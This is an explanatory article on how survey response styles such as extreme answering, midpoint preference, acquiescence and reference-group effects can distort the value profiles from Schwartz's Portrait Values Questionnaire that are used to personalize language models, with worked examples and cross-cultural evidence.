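# Response styles in the questionnaires used to fit AI systems to a person's values

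## How questionnaire answers become a value profile for an AI system

A response style is a person's tendency to favor certain answer categories on a questionnaire, regardless of the question. Some people choose the ends of a rating scale, others stay near the middle, and some agree with most statements. Survey researchers have long worried about these habits because two people with the same opinion can give different ratings. Researchers have now begun to fit language models (the systems behind chatbots) to individual users, and one way to do this starts with a questionnaire about the user's values. The answers become a value profile, a list of numbers for how much each value matters to the user, and the model's replies depend on this profile. If a response style affects the numbers, the model may treat it as something the user cares about.

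A rating scale is an ordered set of answer categories, each with a number. The alternative is to have people rank items. According to *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021), ranking gives the relative importance of each value, while rating gives its absolute importance and still lets researchers work out a person's priorities. But ratings can only measure absolute importance if one person's 5 means the same as another person's 5.

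### Schwartz's values and the Portrait Values Questionnaire

Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defines basic values as goals that hold across situations, differ in importance, and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. He derives them from needs that every human group has to meet: bodily needs, cooperation with others, and the group's survival. He arranges the values in a circle. Neighboring values are compatible, so one action can serve both, while values on opposite sides conflict. For example, a person who always follows the rules gives up some freedom to decide what to do.

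The circle is a continuum, and Schwartz says explicitly that it can be divided into as many pieces as is useful. His original 1992 theory had ten values. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) divides the circle into the 19 values that AI researchers have since taken up.

| Region of the circle | Values |
|---|---|
| Self-transcendence (the welfare of others) | benevolence–caring, benevolence–dependability, universalism–concern, universalism–nature, universalism–tolerance |
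| Conservation (order and self-restriction) | conformity–interpersonal, conformity–rules, tradition, security–societal, security–personal |
| Self-enhancement (one's own interests) | achievement, power–dominance, power–resources |
| Openness to change (new ideas and experiences) | self-direction–thought, self-direction–action, stimulation |
| On the borders between regions | humility, face (protecting one's public image), hedonism |

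The evidence for 19 separate values is fairly good. Schwartz and his coauthors tested the scheme on 6,059 people in ten countries and could distinguish all 19 statistically, but only after dropping nine of the 57 questions. Humility and interpersonal conformity also tended to overlap. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) recovered the 19 values from 9,590 Chinese participants' answers to a revised version of the questionnaire.

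The Portrait Values Questionnaire has 57 items, three for each value. Each item is a one-sentence portrait of an invented person, such as somebody who cares about being rich. Respondents report how much that person resembles them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"), and never rate "power" or "wealth" by name. The two lowest categories are for people unlike the respondent, and the other four, from "a little like me" upward, are for degrees of likeness. Schwartz found in pretests that respondents use the positive side more, so he gave them finer distinctions there.

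Every portrait describes a person who holds the value, so a respondent who tends to agree with any statement will score higher on all 19 values, and there are no reversed items to offset this. Average scores for the popular values are also close to the top of the scale. In the samples that used the six-point version, caring for people one is close to averaged 5.41, which leaves little room for a habit of answering high to raise the score further.

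To score the questionnaire, the researcher averages the three answers for each value, then usually subtracts the person's average over all the answers, a step called centering. GESIS, a German social-science institute, also recommends centering for the shorter version in the European Social Survey, which measures the ten original values with 21 portraits. GESIS says centering corrects for differences in how people use the scale.

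### From the profile to the model

A value profile is one kind of preference vector, which is any set of numbers that stands for a user's values or preferences. Making a model's output depend on such a vector is called conditioning. There are three ways to give a model a preference vector, and in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tried all three with profiles from the Portrait Values Questionnaire.

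In the simplest method, software turns the numbers into a few sentences describing what the user cares about and puts them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it replies.

Activation steering changes a language model's activations, the intermediate results its layers produce as they process text. Researchers run the model on pairs of texts, one that strongly expresses a value and one that does not, and compute the direction in which the activations differ. They then add that direction to the activations while the model writes, which pushes the reply toward the value.

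Training changes the model's weights, the numbers it originally learned. The model gets pairs of replies to the same question and learns to favor the one that expresses the target value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained a small set of add-on weights for each value and left the original model unchanged. Their steering directions and add-on weights are the same for every user. The system uses a user's answers only to choose which values to apply, so an answering habit can affect the reply only through that choice.

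Ratings for personalization come from questionnaires and from people rating AI responses directly. Developers use the response ratings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people will rate a response and then helps to train or select further responses. Both kinds of rating use the same sort of scale, but questionnaire answers describe the person and cover the same 57 items for everyone, while response ratings describe pieces of output, and two users may never rate the same piece. Poole and Jahanbakhsh prefer value profiles because task-specific signals are tied to the situation they came from, while values should carry over to new situations. Scale use, the way a person or group turns an opinion into a category or number, affects both kinds of rating. In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), for example, listeners each gave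 36 ratings on a five-point scale, and the average was 2.70 in Japan and 1.98 in Argentina.

### The shift-and-stretch model

A simple equation is enough to reason about most of this:

rating = shift + stretch × true importance + noise

or, in symbols, *r* = *a* + *b* × *v* + *e*. The shift *a* and the stretch *b* belong to the person and stay the same from item to item. The true importance *v* changes from value to value, and the noise *e* is new with every answer. The respondent then picks the nearest category. Whatever falls below 1 becomes a 1, and whatever rises above 6 becomes a 6.

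The familiar response styles correspond roughly to different values of the shift and the stretch. A tendency to agree is a positive shift, a preference for the end points is a stretch above one, and a preference for the middle is a stretch below one (with the shift adjusted to keep the answers on the scale).

The equation comes, in slightly different notation, from *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* by Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023). They define the true level as the number that the average respondent would report in the same situation. "True importance" therefore has no units of its own. It is the importance that someone with a shift of zero and a stretch of one would report.

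Their evidence comes from about 3,350 online workers who answered questions on a slider from 0 to 100. Some questions asked about their own well-being. Others had the same right answer for everyone, such as how dark a circle on the screen was, so differences in the answers had to come from scale use or error. When the researchers plotted one demographic group's average answers to these questions against another's, the points lay close to a straight line, as they would if the groups' scale use differed by a shift and a stretch. People who gave high numbers on the questions with one right answer also tended to give high numbers about their own lives. The stretch looked like a lasting trait, with nearly 90 percent of its variance persisting over about seven weeks, compared with roughly half for the shift.

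Only about three fifths of the variation in scale use was common to all questions, and the equation has to treat the rest as noise. This is a problem for a value profile, because a habit specific to questions about money, for example, would look exactly like a value. Kaiser (2026), in slides commenting on the paper, asks whether the results hold outside an American online sample, and adds that even if everyone used the scale alike, the relationship between their inner states and the numbers they choose might be curved. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) is fairly reassuring about curvature, since it reports that most respondents use rating scales linearly or almost linearly.

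A six-category scale is also much coarser than a slider. Rossi, Gilula and Allenby (2001), in *Overcoming scale usage heterogeneity*, had already built a model for such discrete ratings, with a personal location and a personal scale that correspond to shift and stretch. Schwartz and his coauthors used an even simpler model in their 2012 analysis, with a shift but no stretch. They included one common factor that adds the same amount to all of a person's answers, to absorb biases such as agreeing too readily.

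Three items per value are too few to average out the noise. Internal consistency measures how closely the items for one value move together, with 1 being perfect. Schwartz reports an average of .72 across the 19 values, ranging from .48 to .84.

### Same priorities, different ratings

Mara and Jonas are two invented people with identical priorities. To keep the arithmetic short, each rates one portrait for each of five values, without noise. Mara has a shift of 0 and a stretch of 1. Jonas has a shift of 3.2 and a stretch of 0.6, so Jonas gives high ratings that are closer together than Mara's.

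| Value | True importance | Mara's rating | Jonas before rounding | Jonas's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caring for close others | 5.6 | 6 | 6.56 | 6 |
| Freedom of action | 4.8 | 5 | 6.08 | 6 |
| Personal security | 4.0 | 4 | 5.60 | 6 |
| Tradition | 3.0 | 3 | 5.00 | 5 |
| Wealth | 1.8 | 2 | 4.28 | 4 |

On wealth, Mara answers "not like me" and Jonas answers "somewhat like me". Toward the top of the scale, Jonas's answers lose information. His 6.56 would round to 7, which the scale does not have, and three values that he holds in a clear order are now tied. Rescaling these five numbers later cannot restore that order.

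Now suppose that Jonas has no such habit, uses the scale as Mara does, and cares a great deal about other people, freedom and safety, nearly as much about tradition, and moderately about money. True importances of 6, 6, 6, 5 and 4 produce the same ratings, so the same answer sheet fits two different accounts of what Jonas wants from life.

Replacing every true importance *v* with *d* × *v* + *c*, for any number *c* and any positive *d*, leaves every rating unchanged if the stretch also changes from *b* to *b*/*d* and the shift from *a* to *a* − *bc*/*d*. Longer questionnaires of the same kind do not help, since each new answer fits both sets of numbers equally well. Benjamin and colleagues similarly object that methods that estimate scale use from the answers they are meant to correct confuse differences in habit with differences in what people are reporting. Separating the two requires information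 from outside the ratings, either an assumption (for instance, that everybody's values matter equally on average) or extra questions with a known answer.

Researchers disagree about what a person's average rating across all values means. The usual practice treats it as an artifact and subtracts it. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, object that respondents generally understand what the categories mean, so a person who rates all values low may not be guided by them much, while one with high ratings may be more guided by values in general. The choice affects much of the variation in the data. In Borg and Bardi's first five samples, people's average ratings correlated at .978 or higher with the first principal component, the single dimension that captures the most variation between respondents, and that component held between 27 and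 46 percent of the variance. But a widespread habit of answering high or low would produce a strong common component, and so would real differences in how much people live by their values.

An AI system has to act on one account or the other, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Suppose a system instructs the model to favor the user's two highest values. For Mara these are caring and freedom of action. For Jonas three values tie, and some detail of the software, perhaps the order of the list, determines which one is dropped. Jonas may then get advice that leans toward safety where Mara's leans toward independence, although by the first account they want the same things. By the second account Jonas values safety as much as freedom, and correcting Jonas's profile to match Mara's would erase a real difference between them. Many differences in scale use would not affect a reply, because the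 top two values stay the same if a shift is small enough to keep every answer away from the ends of the scale and the rounding boundaries. The central question is when a difference in scale use, or the correction for it, changes what the AI does.

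## Extreme, midpoint and agreeing response styles

The shift and the stretch describe how a habit changes a person's ratings, but not why the person has the habit or how a researcher could tell it from an opinion. *Response Styles in Survey Research*, by Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas, reviews several decades of work on both questions. Most of that work concerns extreme response style, midpoint response style, acquiescence, and disacquiescence, which is a tendency to disagree with statements regardless of their content.

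### Extreme response style

Someone with an extreme response style picks the lowest and highest categories more often than their opinions warrant. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rate something they like fairly strongly as a 6 and something they mildly dislike as a 1, so their ratings spread out. Their mean rating moves toward whichever end their opinions already favored, which on a values questionnaire is usually the top.

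A response style can change the rank order of a person's values. *Constrained Dual Scaling for Detecting Response Styles in Categorical Data* defines a response style as a monotone but nonlinear mapping from opinions to the scale. This means that a stronger opinion never gets a lower rating, but equal differences in opinion can get unequal differences in rating. (A pure shift or stretch is linear, so it would not count as a response style under this definition.) Such a mapping can tie two answers but never reverse them. However, the score for a value is an average of three answers, and the order of two averages can reverse. For example, a person without any response style might answer 5, 5 and 5 for tradition and 6, 6 and 4 for achievement, which puts achievement first with 5.33 against 5. If a preference for the end points turns every 5 into a 6 and leaves the 4 unchanged, tradition rises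 to 6 while achievement stays at 5.33, so an AI system that acts on the user's top value would act on tradition instead of achievement.

Certainty is one likely cause of extreme answers. Among the studies that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas review, Naemi, Beal and Payne found that people who are decisive, prefer simple thinking and dislike ambiguity answer more extremely, and Gibbons and colleagues found that people do so on topics they feel involved in. Less educated people also tend to choose the ends of the scale more, although two of the studies found no effect. People choose the ends more on the telephone than on paper, and less when every category has a verbal label.

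Many researchers have suspected that people give extreme answers out of laziness, since choosing an end of the scale saves the work of grading one's opinion. Henninger and Plieninger (2020), in *Different styles, different times*, tested this by timing every click in three online studies with 161, 154 and 786 respondents. Extreme answers were no faster than other answers. People with a stronger extreme response style were slower than other people, particularly when they chose an inner category. A difference of 0.3 in the style, on a scale from 0 to 1, was associated with response times that were 22, 15 and 8 percent longer in the three studies. These longer times make it unlikely that the respondents were rushing, though they don't prove careful thought.

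### Midpoint response style

A preference for the middle category moves a respondent's mean toward the center of the scale and reduces the spread of their answers. Many values end up tied or nearly tied, so their order depends on a few one-step differences that noise can easily reverse. The Portrait Values Questionnaire has six categories and no middle one, so a respondent who would prefer the middle has to choose between 3 and 4, which both indicate some resemblance to the person described.

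Caution seems to affect response style. Cabooter, whose work Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe, measured without rating scales whether people are more concerned with preventing losses or pursuing gains. People more concerned with losses used the midpoint more, while those more concerned with gains used the end points more. Another study they review links midpoint answers to evasiveness. People also choose the midpoint more when they answer in a second language.

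Low effort explains some midpoint answers but probably not the typical one. In the two studies by Henninger and Plieninger that offered a midpoint, choosing it took about 20 percent longer than choosing a side, which suggests that most people weigh the statement first. But people with a strong tendency to choose the midpoint did so faster than others.

The shift-and-stretch model treats the extreme and midpoint styles as opposites, but researchers have not settled whether they are. *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles as Opposite Poles* notes that some models put the two on a single dimension and others on separate ones, and that the choice affects how to correct the scores. The evidence leans toward the styles being related but separate. Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Validity of Three IRT Models for Measuring and Controlling Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles*,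 report a correlation of −.40 between the two among 7,570 German students, whereas true opposites would have a correlation of −1. Weijters (2006), in *Response Styles in Consumer Research*, found two large groups among respondents who save effort. One overused the midpoint, and the other overused the midpoint and both ends, a pattern that no single stretch can describe.

### Acquiescence

People with an agreeing response style agree with statements that they would, on reflection, reject or feel neutral about. On the Portrait Values Questionnaire, they score higher on every value. The spread of their scores stays about the same until ratings start to reach the top category, and then it narrows. If the style adds the same amount to every answer, the rank order of their values stays the same except for ties at the top.

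However, a tendency to agree may raise a value's score more when its portraits are harder to understand. Knowles and Condon found that people agree more when they have a second mental task to deal with, and several older studies found that people are more likely to agree with both a statement and its opposite when the wording is complex. Henninger and Plieninger found that agreeing took 21 to 54 percent longer than a person's average answer, which fits fairly well with the idea that people end up agreeing when a statement gives them trouble.

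The other common explanation for acquiescence is politeness. Agreeing is courteous when an interviewer reads out a statement, and acquiescence is higher in telephone surveys than in paper or web surveys. Politeness cannot fully explain it, because people also acquiesce in online questionnaires, where no interviewer is present. Acquiescence also tends to be higher among people with less education.

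Disacquiescence lowers scores just as acquiescence raises them, but the same person can show both. Weijters cites data from Bachman and O'Malley in which people who agreed disproportionately often also disagreed disproportionately often. Researchers who keep only the difference between the two lose this information.

### Measuring the three styles

The standard indices are simple counts:

extreme share = answers in the lowest or highest category ÷ all answers

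midpoint share = answers in the middle category ÷ all answers

net agreement = (agreements − disagreements) ÷ all answers, counted over pairs of items with opposite wording

The pairs are there to cancel out opinions. Someone who likes dogs agrees with "I like having dogs around" and disagrees with "Dogs annoy me", which adds up to zero. Someone who agrees with everything gets a score of 1. Petra, an invented respondent, answered these ten items on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

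| Statement | Answer | Opposite statement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I enjoy cooking | 5 | Cooking is a chore | 4 |
| Buses are a good way to travel | 4 | I avoid buses when I can | 2 |
| I like having dogs around | 5 | Dogs annoy me | 1 |
| I follow the news closely | 3 | I pay little attention to the news | 4 |
| I plan holidays well ahead | 5 | I leave holiday plans to the last minute | 3 |

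Four of Petra's ten answers are a 1 or a 5, so her extreme share is .40. Two are a 3, so her midpoint share is .20. She agrees six times and disagrees twice, so her net agreement is (6 − 2) ÷ 10 = .40.

Some researchers vary these formulas by counting only the pairs in which a person agrees with both statements (one in five for Petra), and others give strong agreement more weight. Weijters considers the choice fairly inconsequential, since the variants weight the same information differently. The number of items matters more. With ten answers, changing one answer shifts a share by a tenth. One problem with opposite wording is that Petra may sincerely agree with both statements, because she enjoys cooking and still finds it a chore.

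Computing the indices from the value questionnaire itself saves time, but an opinion and a habit can then produce the same count. In the example of Mara and Jonas, three of Jonas's five ratings were 6s, so his extreme share is .60, while Mara's is .20. The index would classify Jonas as an extreme responder, which is misleading whether his 6s are simply his opinions or come from a habit of squeezing his ratings together. Net agreement has the same problem, because without opposite items anyone who holds many values strongly will look acquiescent.

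Weijters therefore recommends avoiding methods that measure opinions and styles from the same answers, including the model by Rossi and colleagues. The alternative is to measure style with a separate set of items on many unrelated subjects. Hardly any attitude would lead someone to choose the end points on cooking, buses, banking and holidays alike, so opinions average out across the items while the habit of choosing end points remains. For one study, Weijters drew 52 items at random from different scales in a handbook of marketing research, and the average correlation between them was only .07.

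De Beuckelaer, Weijters and Rutten (2010) compared the two methods on Dutch survey data in *Using ad hoc measures for response styles*. According to Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas's summary, the two measures of extreme response style correlated moderately to strongly, but the two measures of acquiescence had a low to very low correlation. An acquiescence score computed from value ratings may therefore have little to do with acquiescence.

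Zhang and Wang used 60 unrelated items with seven response categories. On average, students chose an extreme category on 29% of items and the midpoint on 16%. Equal use of all seven categories would give 29% and 14%, so the average student hardly favored the ends or the middle. But students differed a lot, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points in their share of extreme answers. If every student had the same 29% probability of an extreme answer on each item, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 6 points.

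### Careless answering

Random clicking on a five-point scale gives, on average, an extreme share of .40 and a midpoint share of .20, the same as Petra's. The only hint that Petra was doing something else is the net agreement, which would be near zero for random clicking, and ten answers are too few to be sure.

A person with a response style reports their opinion in a distorted way, so there is an underlying opinion to recover, whereas a careless person answers without taking in the statement. Alarcon and Lee (2022), in *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, distinguish random clicking from patterned carelessness, such as choosing 4 all the way down the page. The patterned kind is easy to mistake for a response style. On the Portrait Values Questionnaire, a column of 5s would look like strong acquiescence and would leave all 19 values tied.

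Some checks detect carelessness directly, by flagging people who spend less than about two seconds per item or who agree with a statement like "I eat rocks". Other checks flag long runs of the same answer or statistically unusual combinations, but these can also flag honest respondents, including those with a strong response style. For this reason, Alarcon and Lee used only the direct checks to clean their data from 743 American online workers. They found a modest overall relationship between carelessness and the extreme and midpoint styles, which varied with the type of scale and the type of carelessness. Removing careless respondents will therefore not remove response styles. A system that serves one user could in principle correct for a response style, but it would have to repeat the questions after careless answers.

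### Stability

A temporary response style would average out if people filled in the questionnaire a few times. Showing that a style lasts is difficult because a person who gives the same answers to the same questions a year later may just have the same opinions. Rorer made this objection in 1965, in a review that dismissed response styles as a myth. To answer it, a study has to ask the same people about different, unrelated things each time.

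Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert (2010), in *The stability of individual response styles*, gave the same respondents two online questionnaires a year apart, with no items in common. They estimated all four styles together, separating a lasting part from a part specific to each occasion. The lasting part was substantial, and for acquiescence it made up about 60 percent of the variance. Demographic variables explained only 1.4 to 8.3 percent of the variance, depending on the style, so a user's age, gender and education are a poor substitute for measuring the style.

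Extreme and agreeing response styles are also partly stable over longer periods. In *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years*, Wetzel, Ludtke and colleagues (2016) drew random sets of items from a German panel study. On average, a stable trait explained between 49 and 59 percent of the variance in how strongly people showed the two styles at a given time.

A person's response style can vary somewhat even within one sitting. *The individual consistency of acquiescence and extreme response style in self-report questionnaires*, by the same group as the one-year study, compared nine models of how a style might develop over a questionnaire. In the best model, a common tendency affected every part equally, with some carry-over from each part to the next. So a few unrelated items at the end of a values questionnaire would capture most, but not all, of the response style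 in the value ratings. A measurement from years before would capture perhaps half, and retaking the questionnaire would mostly reproduce the lasting part.

### How much bias the styles cause

Response styles can inflate correlations between attitudes. In a study that Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas discuss, Baumgartner and Steenkamp found a correlation of .28 between consumers' health consciousness and their ethnocentrism, two attitudes with no obvious connection. It fell to .02 after they controlled for response styles. The correlation between health consciousness and quality consciousness, which one would expect to be real, fell from .40 to .20. Response styles can also create an apparent trait. Using data from a German population survey, *Psychometric re-evaluation of the locus of control short scale (IE-4)* attributes an apparent second dimension of a four-item questionnaire to acquiescence.

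Other results show much smaller effects. Zhang and Wang measured students' confidence in their own learning with nine rating items and compared it with their grades. The correlation was .56 before correction and .53, .54 and .55 after three corrections based on item response theory, a family of statistical models for the probability of each answer. Response styles had affected the confidence scores, which correlated at .17 with the share of extreme answers on unrelated items before the correction and hardly at all afterward. But this made almost no difference to the correlation between confidence and grades.

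The two sets of results are compatible. When both measures are rating scales, the same response style affects both and makes them correlate. It has little effect on a grade average, which is not an agreement rating.

Plieninger studied the size of the bias more systematically in a simulation, published as "Mountain or molehill?" and summarized in a dissertation, *Towards a deeper understanding of response styles through psychometrics* (2018). Plieninger generated answers from known traits, adding extreme response style and acquiescence under a wide range of conditions, then analyzed the answers as if the styles did not exist and compared the results with the truth. The bias in reliability estimates and correlations was small to negligible in many situations, but it grew as the correlation between the trait and the style grew. This makes sense because a style correlated with the trait systematically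 pushes the scores of people high and low on the trait apart or together, while an unrelated style only adds noise.

This is reassuring for survey research, but less so for a profile of one person. Suppose a style adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to a trait with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is unrelated to the trait. The scores' correlations with other variables shrink by only about 4 percent, which few researchers would notice. Still, about a third of people get a score that is off by more than 0.3. These errors largely cancel across a sample, but they don't cancel for a single user whose profile steers an AI system.

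### Error or part of personality?

Researchers traditionally treat response styles as error. *Response Styles in Survey Research* takes this view and urges researchers to do whatever they can to control for styles. *Competing for the same value segments*, a study of Dutch voters, also takes this view, and holds that a person who uses categories 1 and 2 can have the same value profile as one who uses 2 and 3. The best argument for treating styles as error applies even if a style is a real trait. A tendency that shows up equally in answers about buses and about holidays carries no information about how much someone cares about tradition in particular, so it contaminates the tradition score.

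The opposing view is that response styles look like traits because they persist for eight years and across unrelated subjects. Wetzel and colleagues suggest that they might be worth studying for their own sake. Links to personality questionnaires are weak evidence that response styles are traits, because those questionnaires also use rating scales, so the same habit could produce both scores. Naemi and colleagues asked a close friend to rate the person instead, but the friend also used a rating scale. Cabooter's results are better evidence because that personality measure had no rating scale on which the habit could appear.

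In *Subjective data, objective data and the role of bias in predictive modelling*, Tempelaar, Rienties and Nguyen (2020) found that response styles accounted for part of the variation in both course performance and questionnaire scores among 1,080 first-year students in a Dutch mathematics and statistics course. They conclude that the supposed bias helps to predict results. But the students came from 57 countries and had very different schooling in mathematics, so a style could predict grades just because it is associated with a certain kind of schooling. The styles showed no relation to records of how the students worked, such as the number of attempts at an exercise.

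Both sides can be right about much of this. If Jonas chooses high numbers because he is agreeable, that is a fact about his personality, but a value profile has no entry for agreeableness and would record it under safety and tradition instead. Certainty is a harder case because a decisive person who gives a 6 where others would give a 5 may be more committed to the value. Correcting for response style would then remove part of what the questionnaire is supposed to measure. One could look at what people give up for the value, since a preference for end points is unlikely to make anyone turn down a better-paid job to stay near their parents.

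## Differences in scale use between countries and languages

Response styles also differ on average between countries. Personal habits may distort different users' profiles in opposite directions, but a habit that is common in a country distorts most profiles there in the same direction.

### Response styles in different countries

*Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales* (Chen, Lee and Stevenson, 1995) compared eleventh-grade students in four countries. The students answered 57 items about school and daily life on a scale from 1 to 7.

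| | Japan | Taiwan | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 944 | 1,357 | 687 | 2,174 |
| Midpoint answers, out of 57 | 17.0 | 15.0 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| End-point answers, out of 57 | 13.0 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 15.0 |

Chen and colleagues call the differences between countries small. That seems right for use of the end points, where their statistics imply that country accounts for about 2 percent of the variation between students. For use of the midpoint, the figure is about 10 percent, and the gap between Japan and the United States is nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which most psychologists would call large. Canadian and Japanese students used the end points about equally often, so end-point use doesn't divide East from West.

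Within Japan, Taiwan and the United States, students who endorsed individualism chose the end points somewhat more often, with correlations between .21 and .24. But individualism was also measured with 7-point ratings, so a tendency to choose 7 would raise both a student's individualism score and their use of the end points.

To test whether response style explained the differences in average ratings, Chen and colleagues merged the categories on each side of the midpoint, then also dropped the midpoint answers. The share of an item's variance explained by country barely changed, averaging 20 percent before the merging, 22 percent after it, and 20 percent without the midpoints. Most gaps between East Asian and North American students were half a point to a full point, too large for these styles to explain. American and Canadian averages were closer, and the number of items on which they differed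 significantly fell from 27 to fewer than 20. Merging categories does not correct for acquiescence, because someone who agrees too readily still ends up on the "agree" side.

Response style seems to matter more for some traits than for others. *The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* concludes that response styles may partly explain the puzzling ranking of countries on self-reported conscientiousness.

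In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?*, Anne-Wil Harzing (2017) summarizes her larger comparison of 26 countries. People in northern and western Europe agreed less and disagreed more than people in southern Europe and most of Latin America. Japan had the lowest acquiescence, the highest disacquiescence and the most midpoint answers of all 26 countries. Respondents in China and Hong Kong also favored the midpoint and avoided the ends of the scale, while those in India and Malaysia did roughly the opposite, so there is no single Asian response style. A country is also not always the right unit of comparison, since Malaysians of Chinese descent answered differently from Malays and mostly fell between them and respondents in China and Hong Kong.

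Researchers have tried to explain these patterns with cultural dimensions such as power distance, the degree to which people accept unequal power, but the results conflict. Harzing found more acquiescence in countries with high power distance, and so did *Cross-cultural application of a practice-oriented acquiescence measure*, which used data from 236,089 consumers in 30 countries. Data from about 18,000 employees in 19 countries showed the opposite. Power distance is a property of a country, so these comparisons rest on only 19 to 30 data points, however many people were surveyed. It would be unwise to predict a country's response style from its culture scores.

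### The language of the questionnaire

People who speak two languages may answer the same question differently in each. In *Does the Use of English-language Questionnaires in Cross-national Research Obscure National Differences?*, Harzing (2005) gave 3,419 students in 24 countries a questionnaire in either English or their own language, distributing the versions as randomly as possible within each country. Answers differed less between countries on the English version for 64 of the 68 questions, and the reduction was statistically significant for 58 of them.

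Scale use is one possible explanation, since people choose the midpoint more in a second language and, in the 26-country study, also chose the end points less. But this compression alone cannot produce the 2005 result. Harzing divided the variation between countries by the variation within them, and if English compressed everyone's answers equally, both would shrink and the ratio would stay the same. Students may also have understood the English questions less well, which would add noise within countries, or their response habits may have become more alike. Harzing set out to test another explanation, cultural accommodation, the idea that people unconsciously take on some of the attitudes that go with the language they are using.

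An earlier paper, Harzing's *Does Language Influence Response Styles?* (2004), supports the view that these differences involve more than a shift and a stretch of the scale. It used data from 14 countries and standardized each person's answers within each topic, which removes that person's average and spread. Language still made a significant difference in 25 of 51 comparisons on cultural values and 16 of 34 on the ideal job, but only 5 of 21 on reasons for choosing a course. These proportions are probably somewhat inflated, because Harzing kept only the comparisons in which the native-language group differed from British students, and that selects groups whose averages happened to be off by chance. This selection would not easily explain why the rate for values and jobs was about twice the rate for course choices.

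The homogenizing effect of English depends on the question format. *Language effects in international mail surveys* (Harzing, 2018) describes later work with business students in which the effect was smaller on 7-point scales than on 5-point scales. It was smaller still when students ranked solutions to leadership dilemmas, where English significantly reduced differences for only a quarter of the solutions. Real accommodation should also appear in rankings, so this result favors scale use as the explanation, although a work dilemma is more concrete than a statement about values.

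Translators' choices also affect answers. In International Social Survey Programme data, adding an intensifying word to an answer label increased extreme responding but didn't affect acquiescence. A user in Athens could therefore get a different profile from the Greek version of an AI system's questionnaire than from the English one.

### The reference-group effect

If people in one country rate tradition half a point higher than people in another, they may value tradition more, or they may use higher numbers for everything. The translated portrait may also describe a milder or more appealing person than the original does. Finally, people may judge themselves against those around them, who differ between the two countries. This is called the reference-group effect.

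In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, Heine, Lehman and colleagues use height to show how people rate themselves relative to those around them. A man of 5'9" feels a little tall where men average 5'8", while a man of 5'11" feels a little short where they average 6'0". If both rate how tall they are, the shorter man gives the higher number.

The shift-and-stretch equation needs one more term to cover this:

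*r* = *a* + *b* × (*v* − *w* × *m*) + *e*

Here *m* is the average importance of the value in the person's country, and *w* is how strongly people judge themselves against that average, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). If both countries have a shift of 0 and a stretch of 1, a real one-point difference between them shrinks to half a point when *w* is 0.5 and disappears when *w* is 1.

The new term distorts a value profile more than an ordinary shift does, because *m* differs from value to value. Suppose a person's true importances are 5.0 for tradition and 4.6 for freedom, in a country where the averages are 5.0 and 4.0. With *w* at 0.5, the contribution to the rating is 5.0 − 2.5 = 2.5 for tradition and 4.6 − 2.0 = 2.6 for freedom. Freedom now comes out ahead, only because valuing tradition this much is average in that country. Subtracting the person's average rating lowers both numbers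 equally, so it doesn't correct the order.

Scholars in many fields describe East Asians as more collectivist than North Americans, meaning more likely to put the group's goals ahead of their own. But Heine and colleagues noted that of 76 published comparisons of questionnaire scores, 42 went in the expected direction and 34 went against it, about what chance would produce. They then showed a standard questionnaire to 14 academic specialists on Japan, who had lived there for an average of almost 24 years. For all 23 items, most of the specialists' judgments matched the usual description.

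Heine and colleagues then varied the comparison group directly, because the specialists may have merely shared a stereotype, as some psychologists have argued about Japanese collectivism. They asked 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada to rate themselves three times, first with no comparison mentioned, then compared with most Japanese, and then compared with most North Americans. Naming the comparison group changed the answers, and the expected cultural differences grew. In a further study, people from different cultural backgrounds living in one country differed more in collectivism than people in different countries did. This would be expected if people in the same country judge themselves by a shared standard, and it is hard to explain if the cultural difference is a myth.

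The evidence is weaker on how large the effect is when nobody mentions a comparison. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?*, a preprint, tests the effect using people's ratings of their own social and economic position. If people compared themselves only with compatriots, these ratings should be unrelated to national wealth. In large international surveys, people in richer countries clearly rated themselves higher, and the preprint concludes that researchers can mostly take such ratings at face value. But the correlation only rules out the extreme case in which ratings depend entirely on comparison with compatriots, which Heine and colleagues never claimed. If *w* were 0.5, richer countries would still score higher, but by half as much as they should. People may also know more about how rich their country is than about how much it values humility.

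Heine and colleagues discuss a suggestion by Peng, Nisbett and Wong that people value what they lack, which can make ratings show the reverse of a real difference between societies. In one set of data, Singaporean Chinese rated "choosing own goals" higher than Americans did, and Americans rated humility higher than Chinese respondents did. If people gave these ratings because they lacked these things, the ratings may well be sincere. An AI system meant to help people get what they want should perhaps act on them, even though they would mislead a researcher describing the two societies.

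### Measurement invariance

Measurement invariance is the condition that a questionnaire relates to the trait it measures in the same way in every group. The usual test treats each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × value + noise

where the loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit, and the intercept is the answer to expect at a fixed reference level of the value. Every item has its own intercept and loading. The researcher forces more and more of these numbers to be equal across countries and checks whether the model still fits the data.

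| Level | What has to be the same in every country | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items measure which value | The general structure of the values |
| Metric | Also the loadings | How values relate to each other and to attitudes or behavior |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average levels of a value |

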